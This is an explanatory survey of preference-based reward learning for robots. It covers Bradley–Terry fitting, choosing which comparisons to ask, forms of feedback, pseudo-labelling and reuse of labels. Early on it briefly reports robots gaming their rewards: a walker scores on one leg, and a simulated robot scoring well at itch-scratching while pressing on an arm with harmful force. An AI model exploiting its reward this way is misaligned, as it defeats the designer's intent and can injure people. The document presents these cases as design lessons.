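# Learning robot rewards from a few human preferences, and reusing them across tasks, robots and uneven demonstrations

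## How a robot learns a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot by having people compare pairs of its attempts and using an algorithm to infer from their answers what the robot should aim for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward at each moment, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it chooses its actions) to increase the total reward. Somebody has to write the formula that produces those rewards. The preference-based method replaces this formula with a reward model, a learned function that scores each moment of behaviour. An algorithm fits this function to preference labels, each of which records which of two behaviours a person preferred.

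Researchers had tried learning rewards from comparisons on small problems since at least 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used neural networks to extend the method to simulated robots and Atari games, and most later work on robots builds on it.

### Why people compare instead of writing a reward

*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to open a door. The simplest option is to reward the robot only once the door is open. But a robot that starts by moving at random almost never opens it, so it has almost nothing to learn from. A denser reward counts partial progress, such as coming near the handle or changing the door's angle, but the designer then has to combine several aims into one number and find sensors to measure them.

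A robot can also earn a high reward without doing the task as intended. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on its benchmark's own reward, and the walker reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. Language models can now write and revise reward code, and their rewards usually beat human-written ones on benchmark scores, but this problem remains. In tests reported in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's reward itself can be at fault. Two simple hand-scripted policies for a humanoid earned high rewards, one by hopping backwards and the other by rocking in place.

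Designers mostly find such faults by watching the robot, then adjust the reward and try again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected accounts from eight self-driving research teams, all of which had tuned their rewards by trial and error.

People could instead show the robot what to do, but demonstrations are hard to give when a robot has many joints or a body unlike a person's. Pushing a moving robot into the right position can be dangerous, and spoken instructions leave out detail. Numerical ratings avoid these problems but take more mental effort, according to *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which describes a software library for preference learning. With comparisons, a person only has to recognise the better of two attempts. For example, people can tell which of two clips of a one-legged robot looks more like a backflip, even though they couldn't demonstrate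 one in that body.

Comparisons may also be easier for the algorithm to learn from. On simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained some reward models on comparisons and others on exact totals of the true reward. The comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely in scale that they were hard to predict.

### The training loop

PEBBLE serves here as the historical reference, since many later methods modify it or measure themselves against it. It runs as follows.

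1. The robot explores without a task. For the first 10,000 time steps the algorithm rewards it for reaching states far from those already in its memory. A robot acting at random mostly twitches, and a person can make little of two clips of twitching.
2. The algorithm cuts segments, short stretches of recorded behaviour, out of the robot's memory and pairs them up. Segments last 50 time steps in the walking and running tasks and 10 in the tasks for a robot arm. By default it picks pairs for which the current reward model's prediction is closest to fifty-fifty.
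3. A person watches both segments and marks one as better, or marks them as equal. Many versions of the loop also accept "cannot compare" and discard the pair.
4. The algorithm fits the reward model, here a group of three small neural networks, to all the labels collected so far.
5. It rescores everything in the robot's memory with the new reward model, then trains the policy on those scores and on fresh experience. Without the rescoring, the memory would mix scores from several outdated reward models.
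6. After a set interval, 20,000 time steps in the walking tasks, the loop returns to the second step.

With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched a robot trained directly on the true reward in three simulated locomotion tasks. The robot-arm tasks took more, with budgets from 2,500 to 50,000 labels. A program, not a person, gave these labels. When Lee and colleagues answered the questions themselves, they used 50 labels to teach a one-legged robot to backflip and 200 to get the walker to use both legs. Those results are videos of single behaviours, without scores to compare with the benchmark runs.

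Returning to the second step matters because the robot's behaviour changes as it learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

Repeatedly asking for comparisons requires a robot, or a good simulator, that can keep producing new attempts. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) removed that requirement in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their algorithm draws its questions from a fixed set of recordings, fits a reward model to the answers, and then trains a policy on the same recordings using offline reinforcement learning, which needs no new trials. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze. From a small number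 of answers, the robot learned to circle the maze anticlockwise indefinitely, although no recording contained a full circuit.

The offline version avoids the risk and expense of live trials, but if the policy finds a way to exploit the reward model, the person never sees new clips of that behaviour and so can't correct it. Good offline performance also doesn't prove that the reward was learned well. On many standard datasets, Shin and colleagues replaced the true rewards with zeros or a constant and got policies that performed about as well as those trained on the true rewards, or better.

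### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Fitting a reward model to comparisons requires a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R₁ for the sum of the reward model's scores over every time step of the first segment, and R₂ for the same sum over the second. The probability that a person prefers the first is

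P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Only the difference between the totals matters, just as the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

Suppose the totals are 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and P is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Training compares this prediction with the person's answer by means of the cross-entropy loss,

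loss = −[y₁ ln P + y₂ ln(1 − P)],

where (y₁, y₂) is (1, 0) if the person preferred the first segment, (0, 1) if the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. If the person did prefer the first, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the person preferred the second, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training pushes the two totals towards each other and then past each other. The algorithm adds up this loss over all the labels and adjusts the reward model to make the sum small. A single label leaves open which of the 50 time steps made a segment good. The reward model can settle that only by fitting many labels with one function.

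People may not judge clips by summed reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall that ends just before the crash, and another of a car that escapes the wall with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second. Their alternative model keeps the S-shaped formula but replaces summed reward with regret, which is how far each action fell short of the best one available. This model predicted real people's choices better than the summed-reward model did in a simple delivery game.

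The standard model nevertheless works well in practice, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people judge by regret, an algorithm that assumes they judge by summed reward learns a score for how good each action is relative to the best one. Using an exact version of that score as the reward leads to the same best policies. A learned version contains errors, which can do harm, for instance by letting a robot gain reward by going round in circles. Recent work such as *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still uses Bradley–Terry.

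### Segments of different lengths

If both segments last H steps, adding a constant c to the score of every time step raises both totals by c × H. The gap between the totals stays the same, and so does every predicted preference. Labels on segments of equal length therefore cannot determine the constant, and the fitting procedure can produce any value for it.

When the lengths differ, adding a constant to every step's reward can reverse the predicted preference. Suppose one robot finishes a task in 6 steps and another needs 10, and every step scores −1. The totals are −6 and −10, and the model gives the faster robot a 98% chance of being preferred. Adding 2 to every step changes the totals to +6 and +10, and the faster robot's chance falls to 2%, although neither robot's behaviour has changed.

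The same problem can arise in policy training even if the two segments in every labelled pair had equal lengths. Knox and colleagues describe a robot that loses one point for each step until it reaches a goal. If the reward is shifted so that the robot gains one point per step instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In their tests on tasks that end at a goal, the summed-reward model performed very badly until they added a workaround.

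Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to average zero and kept episodes from ending early. They gave a different reason for the second step, which was that ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals part of the task. Dividing each total by its number of steps would also cancel the constant, but at −1 per step both robots in the example would then average −1, and the faster one would get no credit for its speed. This problem arises whenever a reward is transferred from a slow robot to a fast one.

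### How little one answer contains

The answer to a question with two options can at best halve the possibilities, which is one bit of information. Ten answers can therefore distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, candidate reward functions, and a neural network can represent vastly more than that. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a person comparing a car that speeds up at a junction with one that slows down. The person's answer provides at most one bit, however much information the two recordings contain.

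Most answers are worth less. If the reward model already gives the first segment a probability p of winning, the uncertainty left for the answer to remove is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This equals 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.84 bits at p = 0.73. Part of this uncertainty comes from people answering inconsistently, and would remain even if the true reward were known. The expected information gain, one of the measures that Shin and colleagues use to choose questions, subtracts that part from the total uncertainty about the answer.

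Suppose two candidate reward models are equally plausible, and one gives the first segment a 73% chance of being preferred while the other gives it 27%. Averaged over the two models, the person is equally likely to choose either segment, so the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Knowing which model was right would still leave 0.84 bits of that uncertainty, so the answer provides only 0.16 bits of information, on average, about which model is right. Gathering one bit would require more than six such answers, and each takes a person a few seconds.

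### Programs that stand in for people

Most laboratories cannot collect tens of thousands of labels for one task, so researchers usually test their methods with a scripted teacher, a program that answers comparisons using the benchmark's true reward. It answers immediately, and researchers can use the same hidden reward to measure how well the robot has learned. The basic version adds up the true reward over each segment and always picks the segment with the larger total. It makes no errors from fatigue or misreading a clip, and its choices depend on summed reward, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

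*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced less perfect simulated teachers. One chooses between clips at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and a third puts more weight on the end of each clip. Others declare a tie when two clips are nearly equal, or skip a pair when neither clip shows anything worthwhile. PEBBLE and an older method did well when the answers were correct, and ties and skips helped on a hard four-legged walking task. Both methods often did poorly when some answers were wrong.

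Comparisons with real people are rarer. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful. On one task they were better, apparently because the instructions told people to favour a robot that stood upright. Each human result comes from a single run. A label count obtained with a perfect scripted teacher is probably an optimistic estimate of how many labels people would have to supply.

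### Reusing labels and recordings

In the standard loop, every new task starts with no labels, which *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats as the main obstacle to using the method widely. Much of what people prefer, such as efficient movement and a steady grip, is the same across tasks, so researchers try to reuse labels from one task (the source) on another that has few or none (the target). The two tasks may also involve different embodiments. An embodiment is a robot's body: its shape, joints, possible actions and dynamics (how it moves in response to those actions). If two arms have different numbers of joints, the numbers in their recordings do not correspond one to one.

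Optimal transport, the cheapest way of matching the items of one set to those of another, is one tool for finding which behaviours correspond. Suppose a person has compared two segments of a robot opening a door, and two unlabelled segments show it opening a drawer. Each pairing has a cost that measures how unlike the two behaviours are:

| | Drawer: grips the handle | Drawer: slides past it |
|---|---|---|
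| Door: grips the handle | 1 | 4 |
| Door: slides past it | 3 | 2 |

Each segment has a weight of 0.5, and all the weight of the door segments must move to the drawer segments. Let t be the weight that moves from the door grip to the drawer grip. The rest of the door grip's weight, 0.5 − t, must go to the drawer segment that slides past, and the other door segment fills what remains. The total cost is t + 4(0.5 − t) + 3(0.5 − t) + 2t = 3.5 − 4t, which is lowest, at 1.5, when t has its maximum value of 0.5. This matches the two grips with each other and the two misses with each other. If the person preferred the grip at the door, the algorithm can now label the grip at the drawer as preferred. A label produced by an algorithm instead of a person is called a pseudo-label.

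The lowest-cost matching could pair a success with a failure, and so reverse the label, if the costs reflected where the arm was in the room but not what it did to the handle. Wang and colleagues argue that matching on raw recordings becomes unreliable in this way when tasks differ in their goals or dynamics.

Reward learning can also use the mixed-quality recordings that laboratories accumulate, which include failed and clumsy attempts as well as good ones. Plain imitation would copy the failures, but a reward model can learn from the contrast between a failure and a success. Some of the recordings that Shin and colleagues used came from a robot acting entirely at random.

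Researchers therefore have three ways to reduce the number of labels they need from people. They can learn more from each label by asking better questions and by also using unlabelled recordings. They can reuse labels from other tasks or other robots. Or they can use recordings of uneven quality, where the differences between attempts may already show some of what a person would otherwise have to point out.

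## Choosing what to ask people

A robot may store thousands of segments, but one person will compare perhaps a few dozen pairs, so the algorithm has to choose which pairs to show. Its designer also has to decide what kind of answer to request, since people can do more than pick the better of two segments.

### Asking where reward models disagree

One widely used method, disagreement sampling, trains several reward models on the same labels. Their predictions tend to be similar for behaviour that the labels cover and to differ elsewhere. The version Hejna and Sadigh used draws ten times as many random pairs of segments as it needs. Each reward model predicts the probability that a person prefers the first segment in a pair, and the algorithm keeps the pairs whose predictions have the largest standard deviation.

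Suppose three reward models give the first segment of pair A a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of being preferred, a standard deviation of about 0.33. For pair B, all three predict 0.5, so the standard deviation is zero. A rule that favors pairs with an average prediction near 0.5 rates both pairs equally. Disagreement sampling picks pair A, because either answer will count against at least one of the models.

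The gain from choosing questions instead of asking them at random varies, even when a program gives the answers. Hejna and Sadigh compared disagreement sampling with random questions on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. Disagreement sampling helped on some tasks, most of all opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains robots on the preferences of several teachers at once, found that picking the most uncertain pairs brought only a modest gain and that the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered more.

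### Pairs that people cannot tell apart

A scripted teacher can rank two segments whose true rewards differ by a thousandth. But when Hejna and Sadigh showed the selected pairs to people in 2022, the two clips often looked identical. Reward models use exact joint positions, so their predictions can conflict over differences too small to see. One of the last PEBBLE questions on a window-closing task was a choice between two barely distinguishable arm positions.

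Hejna and Sadigh let users skip such questions, and in the Meta-World tasks they chose the first half of all questions at random. Skipped questions still counted towards the total, which ranged from 36 for steering a dot to a target to 100 for closing a door. One expert user answered the questions in sessions that took between 22 minutes and an hour, including the robot's training between questions. In another test, on a reaching task, four users gave 48 answers per policy, and performance began to fall when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. So few questions were enough only because the reward model had already trained on earlier tasks.

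Clips can also be hard to compare when they look quite different. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) showed five people 105 pairs of clips of a four-legged robot and asked which was closer to a reference clip in body height and tilt. When both clips were about equally far from the reference, as when one robot stands too high and the other too low, people answered "can't decide" for around 60% of pairs. When people did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time, and an answer took about seven seconds.

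Several recent methods screen out such pairs. *SENIOR* (2025) favours segments with clear motion in different directions, because selection by uncertainty can pick clips in which the robot hardly moves. *CLARIFY* (2025) uses earlier answers to learn which pairs are too alike to judge, filters out many of them, and applies disagreement sampling to the rest. Kadokawa and colleagues also change the robot's behaviour by training a new policy from scratch after each round of questions and giving it extra reward for behaving in ways that people can distinguish from earlier policies.

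In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), each participant answered 15 questions chosen by expected information gain and 15 chosen by an older rule that tries to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. They found the information-gain questions easier. Two identical clips have zero expected information gain, because under every candidate reward a person is equally likely to choose either one.

### Predicting whether a pair will get an answer

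Before asking a question, *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of getting an answer. Its teacher is not a person but a vision-language model, a program that takes images and text and replies in text. The model compares one image from each of two attempts and abstains if it sees no clear difference in progress. Each question takes about 30 seconds of computing, several times longer than Kadokawa's participants needed, so abstentions waste a lot of time.

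A small neural network looks at how the two images differ, both overall and region by region, and predicts the probability D that the teacher will answer. It keeps learning from the teacher's answers and abstentions. The method multiplies D by the expected information gain I:

score = D × I.

A pair that would provide 0.5 bits of information but has a 20% chance of an answer scores 0.10, so it ranks below a pair that would provide 0.3 bits but has an 80% chance, which scores 0.24. The method then picks a varied batch from the high-scoring pairs to avoid asking nearly the same question many times.

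With SPEAR, the robot succeeded in 88.9% of trials on six Meta-World tasks at the end of training, compared with 65.1% for an earlier method that used the same teacher and random pairs. Better questions account for only part of that gap, because SPEAR also starts training with a rough reward that a vision-language model writes as code. Wu and colleagues removed this rough reward for a comparison on drawer opening. SPEAR then needed 960 questions to reach 30% success, and the teacher declined 29.6% of them. Random selection needed 1,640, and the teacher declined 55.5%. The teacher gave similar numbers of usable answers, 676 and 729, so SPEAR needed fewer questions mostly because the teacher declined fewer of them, and little because the answers were more informative.

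Another test on drawer opening supports the same conclusion. In it, a program imitated the typical abstentions and errors of vision-language models. The final success rate was 14.0% when pairs were chosen at random, 21.0% when they were chosen by information gain alone, 69.7% by predicted answerability alone, and 80.7% by both. Results varied so much between runs that the difference between 69.7% and 80.7% could be due to chance.

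Wu and colleagues did not try the method on people. It might still work, because both people and vision-language models do better on clearer pairs. When two images were one to five frames apart in a recording, five vision-language models abstained 76% of the time, and only 62% of the answers they gave were right. At 11 to 20 frames apart, 97% were right. Kadokawa's participants made no errors once the difference was large enough. Choosing answerable pairs should therefore reduce wrong labels as well as wasted questions.

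### What each form of answer provides

The table compares five forms of answer. The last column gives the most information an answer could contain, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers, though real answers contain less.

| Form | What the person does | What the learner receives | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | Picks the better of two clips | Which is better, but not by how much | 1 bit for two clips |
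| Ranked triplet | Puts three clips in order | Three ordered pairs | 2.6 bits for three clips |
| Ordinal rating | Puts one clip in a class, say from 1 to 5 | A rough level of quality | 2.3 bits for one clip |
| Named axes | Picks the better of two clips in several respects | Which is better in each respect | 1 bit per axis for two clips |
| Intervention | Takes over the controls | An action better than the robot's own | No fixed limit, since the action can vary continuously |

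The effort a paired comparison takes depends heavily on who answers. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) studied ten adults with paralysis who watched videos of an assistive robot in a kitchen. In 30 minutes they completed about 41 comparisons, or one every 44 seconds, and found this the most tiring method. Choosing the robot's speed, distance and frequency of notifications on a questionnaire took them 4 minutes 10 seconds, and commenting in their own words took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The comparison method was a demanding one, with 153 pairs to get through and no selection among them. Still, if a few settings can express what someone wants, asking about the settings takes less effort.

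Ranking clips yields more ordered pairs than comparing the same clips in separate pairs. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, use ranked triplets to teach a vision model which differences matter to a person. Collecting 200 rankings for one real-robot task took about a day. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds a longer ranking from paired questions by comparing each new clip with clips already in the list. If each comparison halves the possible positions for the new clip, 16 clips need at most 49 answers and yield 120 ordered pairs. Forty-nine separate questions would yield only 49 pairs but could cover 98 different clips. In a ranking, one wrong answer can also misplace a clip relative to many others.

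A person rating clips watches only one clip per label and can record that an attempt was bad, whereas a person comparing two bad clips can only call them equal. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, take one clip from each rating class, rank the clips by predicted reward, and penalise the reward model where its ranking differs from the person's. With simulated teachers and equal numbers of labels, their method achieved higher final scores than PEBBLE and three other methods on four of six tasks. The methods that used pairs needed twice as many clips for the same number of labels.

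Eight people then gave 100 ratings each on one or both of two simple simulated tasks. They could choose how many classes to use, and the number ranged from 4 to 12. Some put only one clip in a class, which puts the information in a rating well below its upper limit. The participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers disagree about whether ratings are harder than comparisons. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes giving numerical scores as more effort than comparing, while Kharyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found ratings easier.

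### Separate answers for speed and care

People often judge how a robot moves as well as what it achieves. For some pairs of segments in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most volunteers preferred the one with the lower true reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A single overall answer combines these judgments, which can cancel each other out.

Suppose a robot sets a table. In recording A it is fast but drops a plate, and in recording B it is slow but puts everything down gently. Give each recording a 1 or a 0 for speed and for care, so that A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), and let the reward be

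R = a × speed + b × care.

Ten people say which recording is better overall, and they split five to five. The Bradley–Terry model fits this split best when the two rewards are equal, so a = b. But a = b = 2 and a = b = −2 fit equally well, so the ten answers don't determine whether speed and care should be rewarded or penalised. A recording that is both fast and careful scores 4 with the positive weights and −4 with the negative ones, while one that is slow and careless scores 0 with either. With the negative weights, the robot would learn to be slow and careless.

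If the same people now answer two questions, nine of ten might say that A is faster, and nine of ten that B is more careful. A separate Bradley–Terry model for each question then puts A ahead by ln 9, about 2.2, on speed, and B ahead by the same amount on care. A fast and careful recording now scores high on both. The answers still don't show how much speed is worth giving up for care, so somebody has to decide that separately.

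In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), labellers watch two complete attempts side by side and pick the better one on each of several axes, such as speed, hygiene or smoothness. The reward model is a vision-language model that takes a video and the name of an axis and outputs a score. Because the name is given as text, the model can treat "speed" and "fast" as related. Training sums the Bradley–Terry loss over all axes and drops ties. The policy then learns to imitate each recording given its scores, and at test time the user requests high scores on the chosen axes.

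Torne and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a real robot arm, using 239 to 325 pairs per task and 20 trials per method. Average success was 75%, compared with 33% for a policy trained on overall preferences for the same number of pairs. Giving the overall method three to six times as many pairs raised its success only to 34%. With the extra pairs, both methods had roughly the same number of labels on three tasks, but on the fourth, folding shorts, the overall method still had far fewer because collecting the rest would have been impractical. The best alternative, which imitated the original demonstrations plus successful attempts, reached 37%.

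One task was to put a cube in whichever of three bowls the user named, which an overall preference can hardly express. Without this task, separate axes averaged 73% and the larger set of overall preferences averaged 39%, so the advantage doesn't depend on it. Among the other three tasks, the difference was greatest in moving toast to a plate (70% against 10%). One attempt might use the spatula but drop the toast, while another might pick the toast up unhygienically with the gripper.

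Labellers invented their own axes only in the toast task, where they used 41 different names. In the other three real tasks, Torne and colleagues fixed the axes in advance. Labelling one axis was about 1.85 times faster than giving an overall preference, because labellers judged several axes in one viewing. Judging a pair on five axes still takes about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall preference.

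### Interventions as preferences

A person supervising a robot can also correct it while it acts. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each correction as a comparison. When the operator takes over with a hand-held controller, the system stores the operator's action as preferred and the robot's proposed action as rejected. Training moves the policy's action towards the preferred one and away from the rejected one.

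A learned weight between 0 and 1 sets how strongly each situation affects the policy. Its target is 1 / (1 + exp(−A)), where A is the estimated long-term value of the human action minus that of the robot's current choice. The target is 0.88 if the human action is better by 2, 0.5 if the two are equally good, and 0.12 if the robot's choice is better by 2. Where nobody has intervened, training pushes the weight towards zero.

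On a real arm, the trained robot pressed a bell in 100% of trials, pushed a ball to its goal in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%. The best of five other methods that use interventions reached 100%, 46% and 66%, so only the ball task shows a clear advantage. Corrections weren't enough by themselves. The system also starts from some successful demonstrations and learns from a reward given by an image classifier that recognises success. When it didn't learn from that reward, success on the bell task fell to 34%.

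Treating corrections as comparisons helps most when the corrections are crude. In one sandbag test, the operator only steered the arm away from danger, not towards the goal. Success fell to 52% with the comparison method, and from 66% to 30% with a rival method that imitates corrections. The comparison still holds for these corrections, because moving away from danger is better than what the robot was about to do, even if it isn't the right way to do the task.

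### With only 20 to 100 answers

A person who takes seven seconds per comparison can label 100 pairs in about 12 minutes. Paired comparisons suit untrained labellers and behaviours that differ visibly, as long as people can skip pairs they can't judge. Each wrong label does more damage in such a small set, which is a reason to choose pairs that are easy to judge over pairs that are more informative in theory.

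Ratings make sense when most attempts are poor, because the reward model can learn that they are poor, not just which is least bad. With twenty ratings, ten classes would get only about two clips each, so three or four classes are probably enough. Rankings suit a small, varied set of recordings that someone can put in order once. Tian and colleagues needed only 20 human rankings on a real robot, but they were adjusting a vision model already trained on many images.

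Asking people to judge each pair on separate axes is worth the extra time when the manner of doing a task matters and may conflict with speed. Judging 20 pairs on five axes gives 100 labels in about the time it takes to give 54 overall preferences. The evidence at this scale comes from simulation. With 70 pairs judged on separate axes, Torne and colleagues reached 84% success at placing two objects in order, compared with 73% from 70 overall preferences and 79% from 350, though the margins of error overlap. With 100 pairs judged on two axes, the robot learned to place a nut quickly on a peg for which it had seen only slow demonstrations. It did not learn to do this from overall preferences.

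Interventions are the best choice when a robot is training in the real world and could break something, because the correction prevents the damage and provides a label. They require an operator who can steer the robot and watches it throughout training. Mo and colleagues' method also applies the corrections directly to the policy, so it produces no reward model to reuse on other tasks or robots.

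## Making a few labels go further on one task

Even with well-chosen questions, a person leaves most of a robot's recordings unjudged. If no earlier task can supply labels, an algorithm can supplement the person's answers with unlabelled recordings, a judge that is easy to consult but unreliable, a rough hand-written reward, other people's answers, or a few good demonstrations. Each source adds an assumption about how the person would have answered. If that assumption is wrong, the reward model learns errors that weren't in anyone's answers.

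### Pseudo-labels from the reward model itself

*SURF* (2022), by Park, Seo and colleagues, is the early reference for pseudo-labels in this field. The reward model first trains on the human labels, then predicts which segment a person would prefer in each unlabelled comparison. When a prediction is nearly certain, the algorithm adds it to the training set as if a person had given it. SURF also trims labelled segments at random to make extra training pairs, on the assumption that slightly shorter segments would have received the same label.

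A typical cut-off for "nearly certain" is 99%, which the Bradley–Terry model reaches when the two clips' total rewards differ by ln 99, or about 4.6. But a reward model can be nearly certain that the wrong clip is better. Suppose the preferred clip in all ten labelled pairs shows the arm on the left of the table. The reward model may learn to score the arm's position, label thousands more pairs that way, and become more certain with each round. These pseudo-labels can't be used to detect the mistake, because the reward model produced them.

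Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared SURF with training on ten labels alone, using offline reinforcement learning in both cases. SURF raised the success rate at opening a simulated door from 36.8% to 74.4%. But on recordings of a one-legged hopping robot, it lowered the score from 36.5 to 9.3, while training with the true reward gave 87.5. Luu and colleagues think inaccurate pseudo-labels caused the drop.

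### Pseudo-labels from similar videos

Their own method, VOTP, takes its pseudo-labels from outside the reward model. It assumes that if a pretrained video model represents two clips similarly, a person would judge them similarly.

1. A video model converts every segment into a list of numbers, its features. The model learned from clips of everyday human activity and gets no further training on robots.
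2. The algorithm takes an unlabelled pair, A and B, and uses optimal transport to match all the labelled segments to these two. Ten labelled pairs contain 20 segments with a weight of 0.05 each, and A and B must each receive a total weight of 0.5. The cost of a match is the distance between the two segments' features.
3. For each labelled pair, the algorithm multiplies the weight that the preferred segment sends to A by the weight that the rejected segment sends to B. It then subtracts the product for the opposite matching. A positive result is evidence that A is better.
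4. It adds up these results and divides by the largest possible sum, which gives a score between −1 and 1. It discards pairs whose score is too close to zero.
5. The reward model trains on the human labels and the remaining pseudo-labels, and a policy then trains on the recordings with the learned reward.

Suppose there are two labelled pairs, so that each of the four segments has a weight of 0.25, and the matching comes out like this:

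| Labelled segment | Weight sent to A | Weight sent to B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, preferred | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pair 1, rejected | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Pair 2, preferred | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Pair 2, rejected | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The first pair contributes 0.20 × 0.20 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0375, and the second contributes 0.15 × 0.15 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0125, for a sum of 0.05. A perfect matching would give 0.25 × 0.25 for each pair, or 0.125 in total. Dividing 0.05 by 0.125 gives a score of 0.4 in favour of A. The cut-off in the Meta-World tests was between 0.35 and 0.45, depending on the task, so this pseudo-label would be kept in only some tasks.

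The method depends on which of the two clips is closer to the preferred examples, which may be why it tolerates changes in appearance. When Luu and colleagues changed the lighting, textures or background of only the unlabelled clips, average success on two tasks stayed between 73.6% and 81.6%, compared with 77.6% without changes.

Average success on four Meta-World tasks, with ten labels from a scripted teacher and 50,000 unlabelled pairs, was as follows:

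| Reward used to train the policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| Learned from 10 labels alone | 31.0% |
| Learned from 10 labels with SURF | 49.0% |
| Zero at every step | 51.4% |
| Learned from 10 labels with VOTP | 67.6% |
| True reward | 71.0% |

A policy trained with no reward succeeded about half the time, because offline training keeps the robot close to the recorded behavior even without a reward. A policy trained with the reward learned from ten labels alone did worse. VOTP beat that second policy by 37 points, but about 20 of those points only undo the harm of the bad reward, and about 16 come from the labels and pseudo-labels. When four people without a robotics background replaced the program that gave the labels, the success rate changed by less than two points on each task.

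Luu and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels against the true reward. More than 90% were correct on six of seven sets of recordings, but only 67% were correct for sweeping a puck into a hole, probably because a puck that stops beside the hole looks much like one that drops in. If such errors are random, they shrink the differences in reward. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to labels that are 95% correct puts the total rewards of the two recordings being compared about 2.9 apart. With labels that are 67% correct, the gap is only 0.7. If the errors all favour the same kind of near miss, the robot learns to produce near misses.

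Outside a benchmark there is no true reward to check the pseudo-labels against, but a person can check them by giving ten extra labels that the algorithm doesn't use. If 95% of the pseudo-labels are correct, at least nine of the ten will match the person's answers about 91% of the time. If only 67% are correct, that happens about 11% of the time.

Luu and colleagues also tested VOTP on a real Sawyer arm, which had to lift a banana from a plate in one task and pull open a drawer in the other. They recorded 50 demonstrations per task by keyboard control (their appendix gives 40 for the banana), half of them successful. A person gave 5 labels for the banana and 10 for the drawer, and the algorithm added 2,000 and 3,000 unlabelled pairs, respectively. They then ran each policy ten times per task.

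| Method | Banana | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Human labels alone | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| VOTP | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

VOTP succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, compared with 10 using the human labels alone, but this difference could be due to chance. Its advantage over imitation, which succeeded 6 times, is harder to explain by chance. In one failed attempt at the banana task, the reward model trained on five labels gave high scores to the part where the robot was failing, while VOTP's reward model gave it low scores. The 2,000 extra pairs contain no new human judgements. Their labels are based on the same five human answers, so a mistake in one of those answers could affect many pairs.

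### Cheap labels with selective checking

An alternative is to let an unreliable program answer most of the questions and ask a better teacher about the doubtful ones. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ROVED that does this. The program is an embedding model, which converts images and text into lists of numbers so that a picture is close to a sentence that describes it. ROVED uses the model to measure how close each image in a segment is to a description of the task, such as "open the door", and labels the segment with the higher total as the better one. Each label takes less than 0.009 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for a large vision-language model. But robots trained on the embedding model's scores alone had no meaningful success.

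ROVED sorts the weaker teacher's labels by comparing them with the reward model's predictions. It measures disagreement as −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model assigns to the segment the weaker teacher preferred. ROVED keeps the label if the disagreement is below a lower limit and reverses it if the disagreement is above 3 ln 10 (about 6.9), which means P is below 0.001. Pairs in between are candidates for labeling by the better teacher, which can be a person or a large vision-language model.

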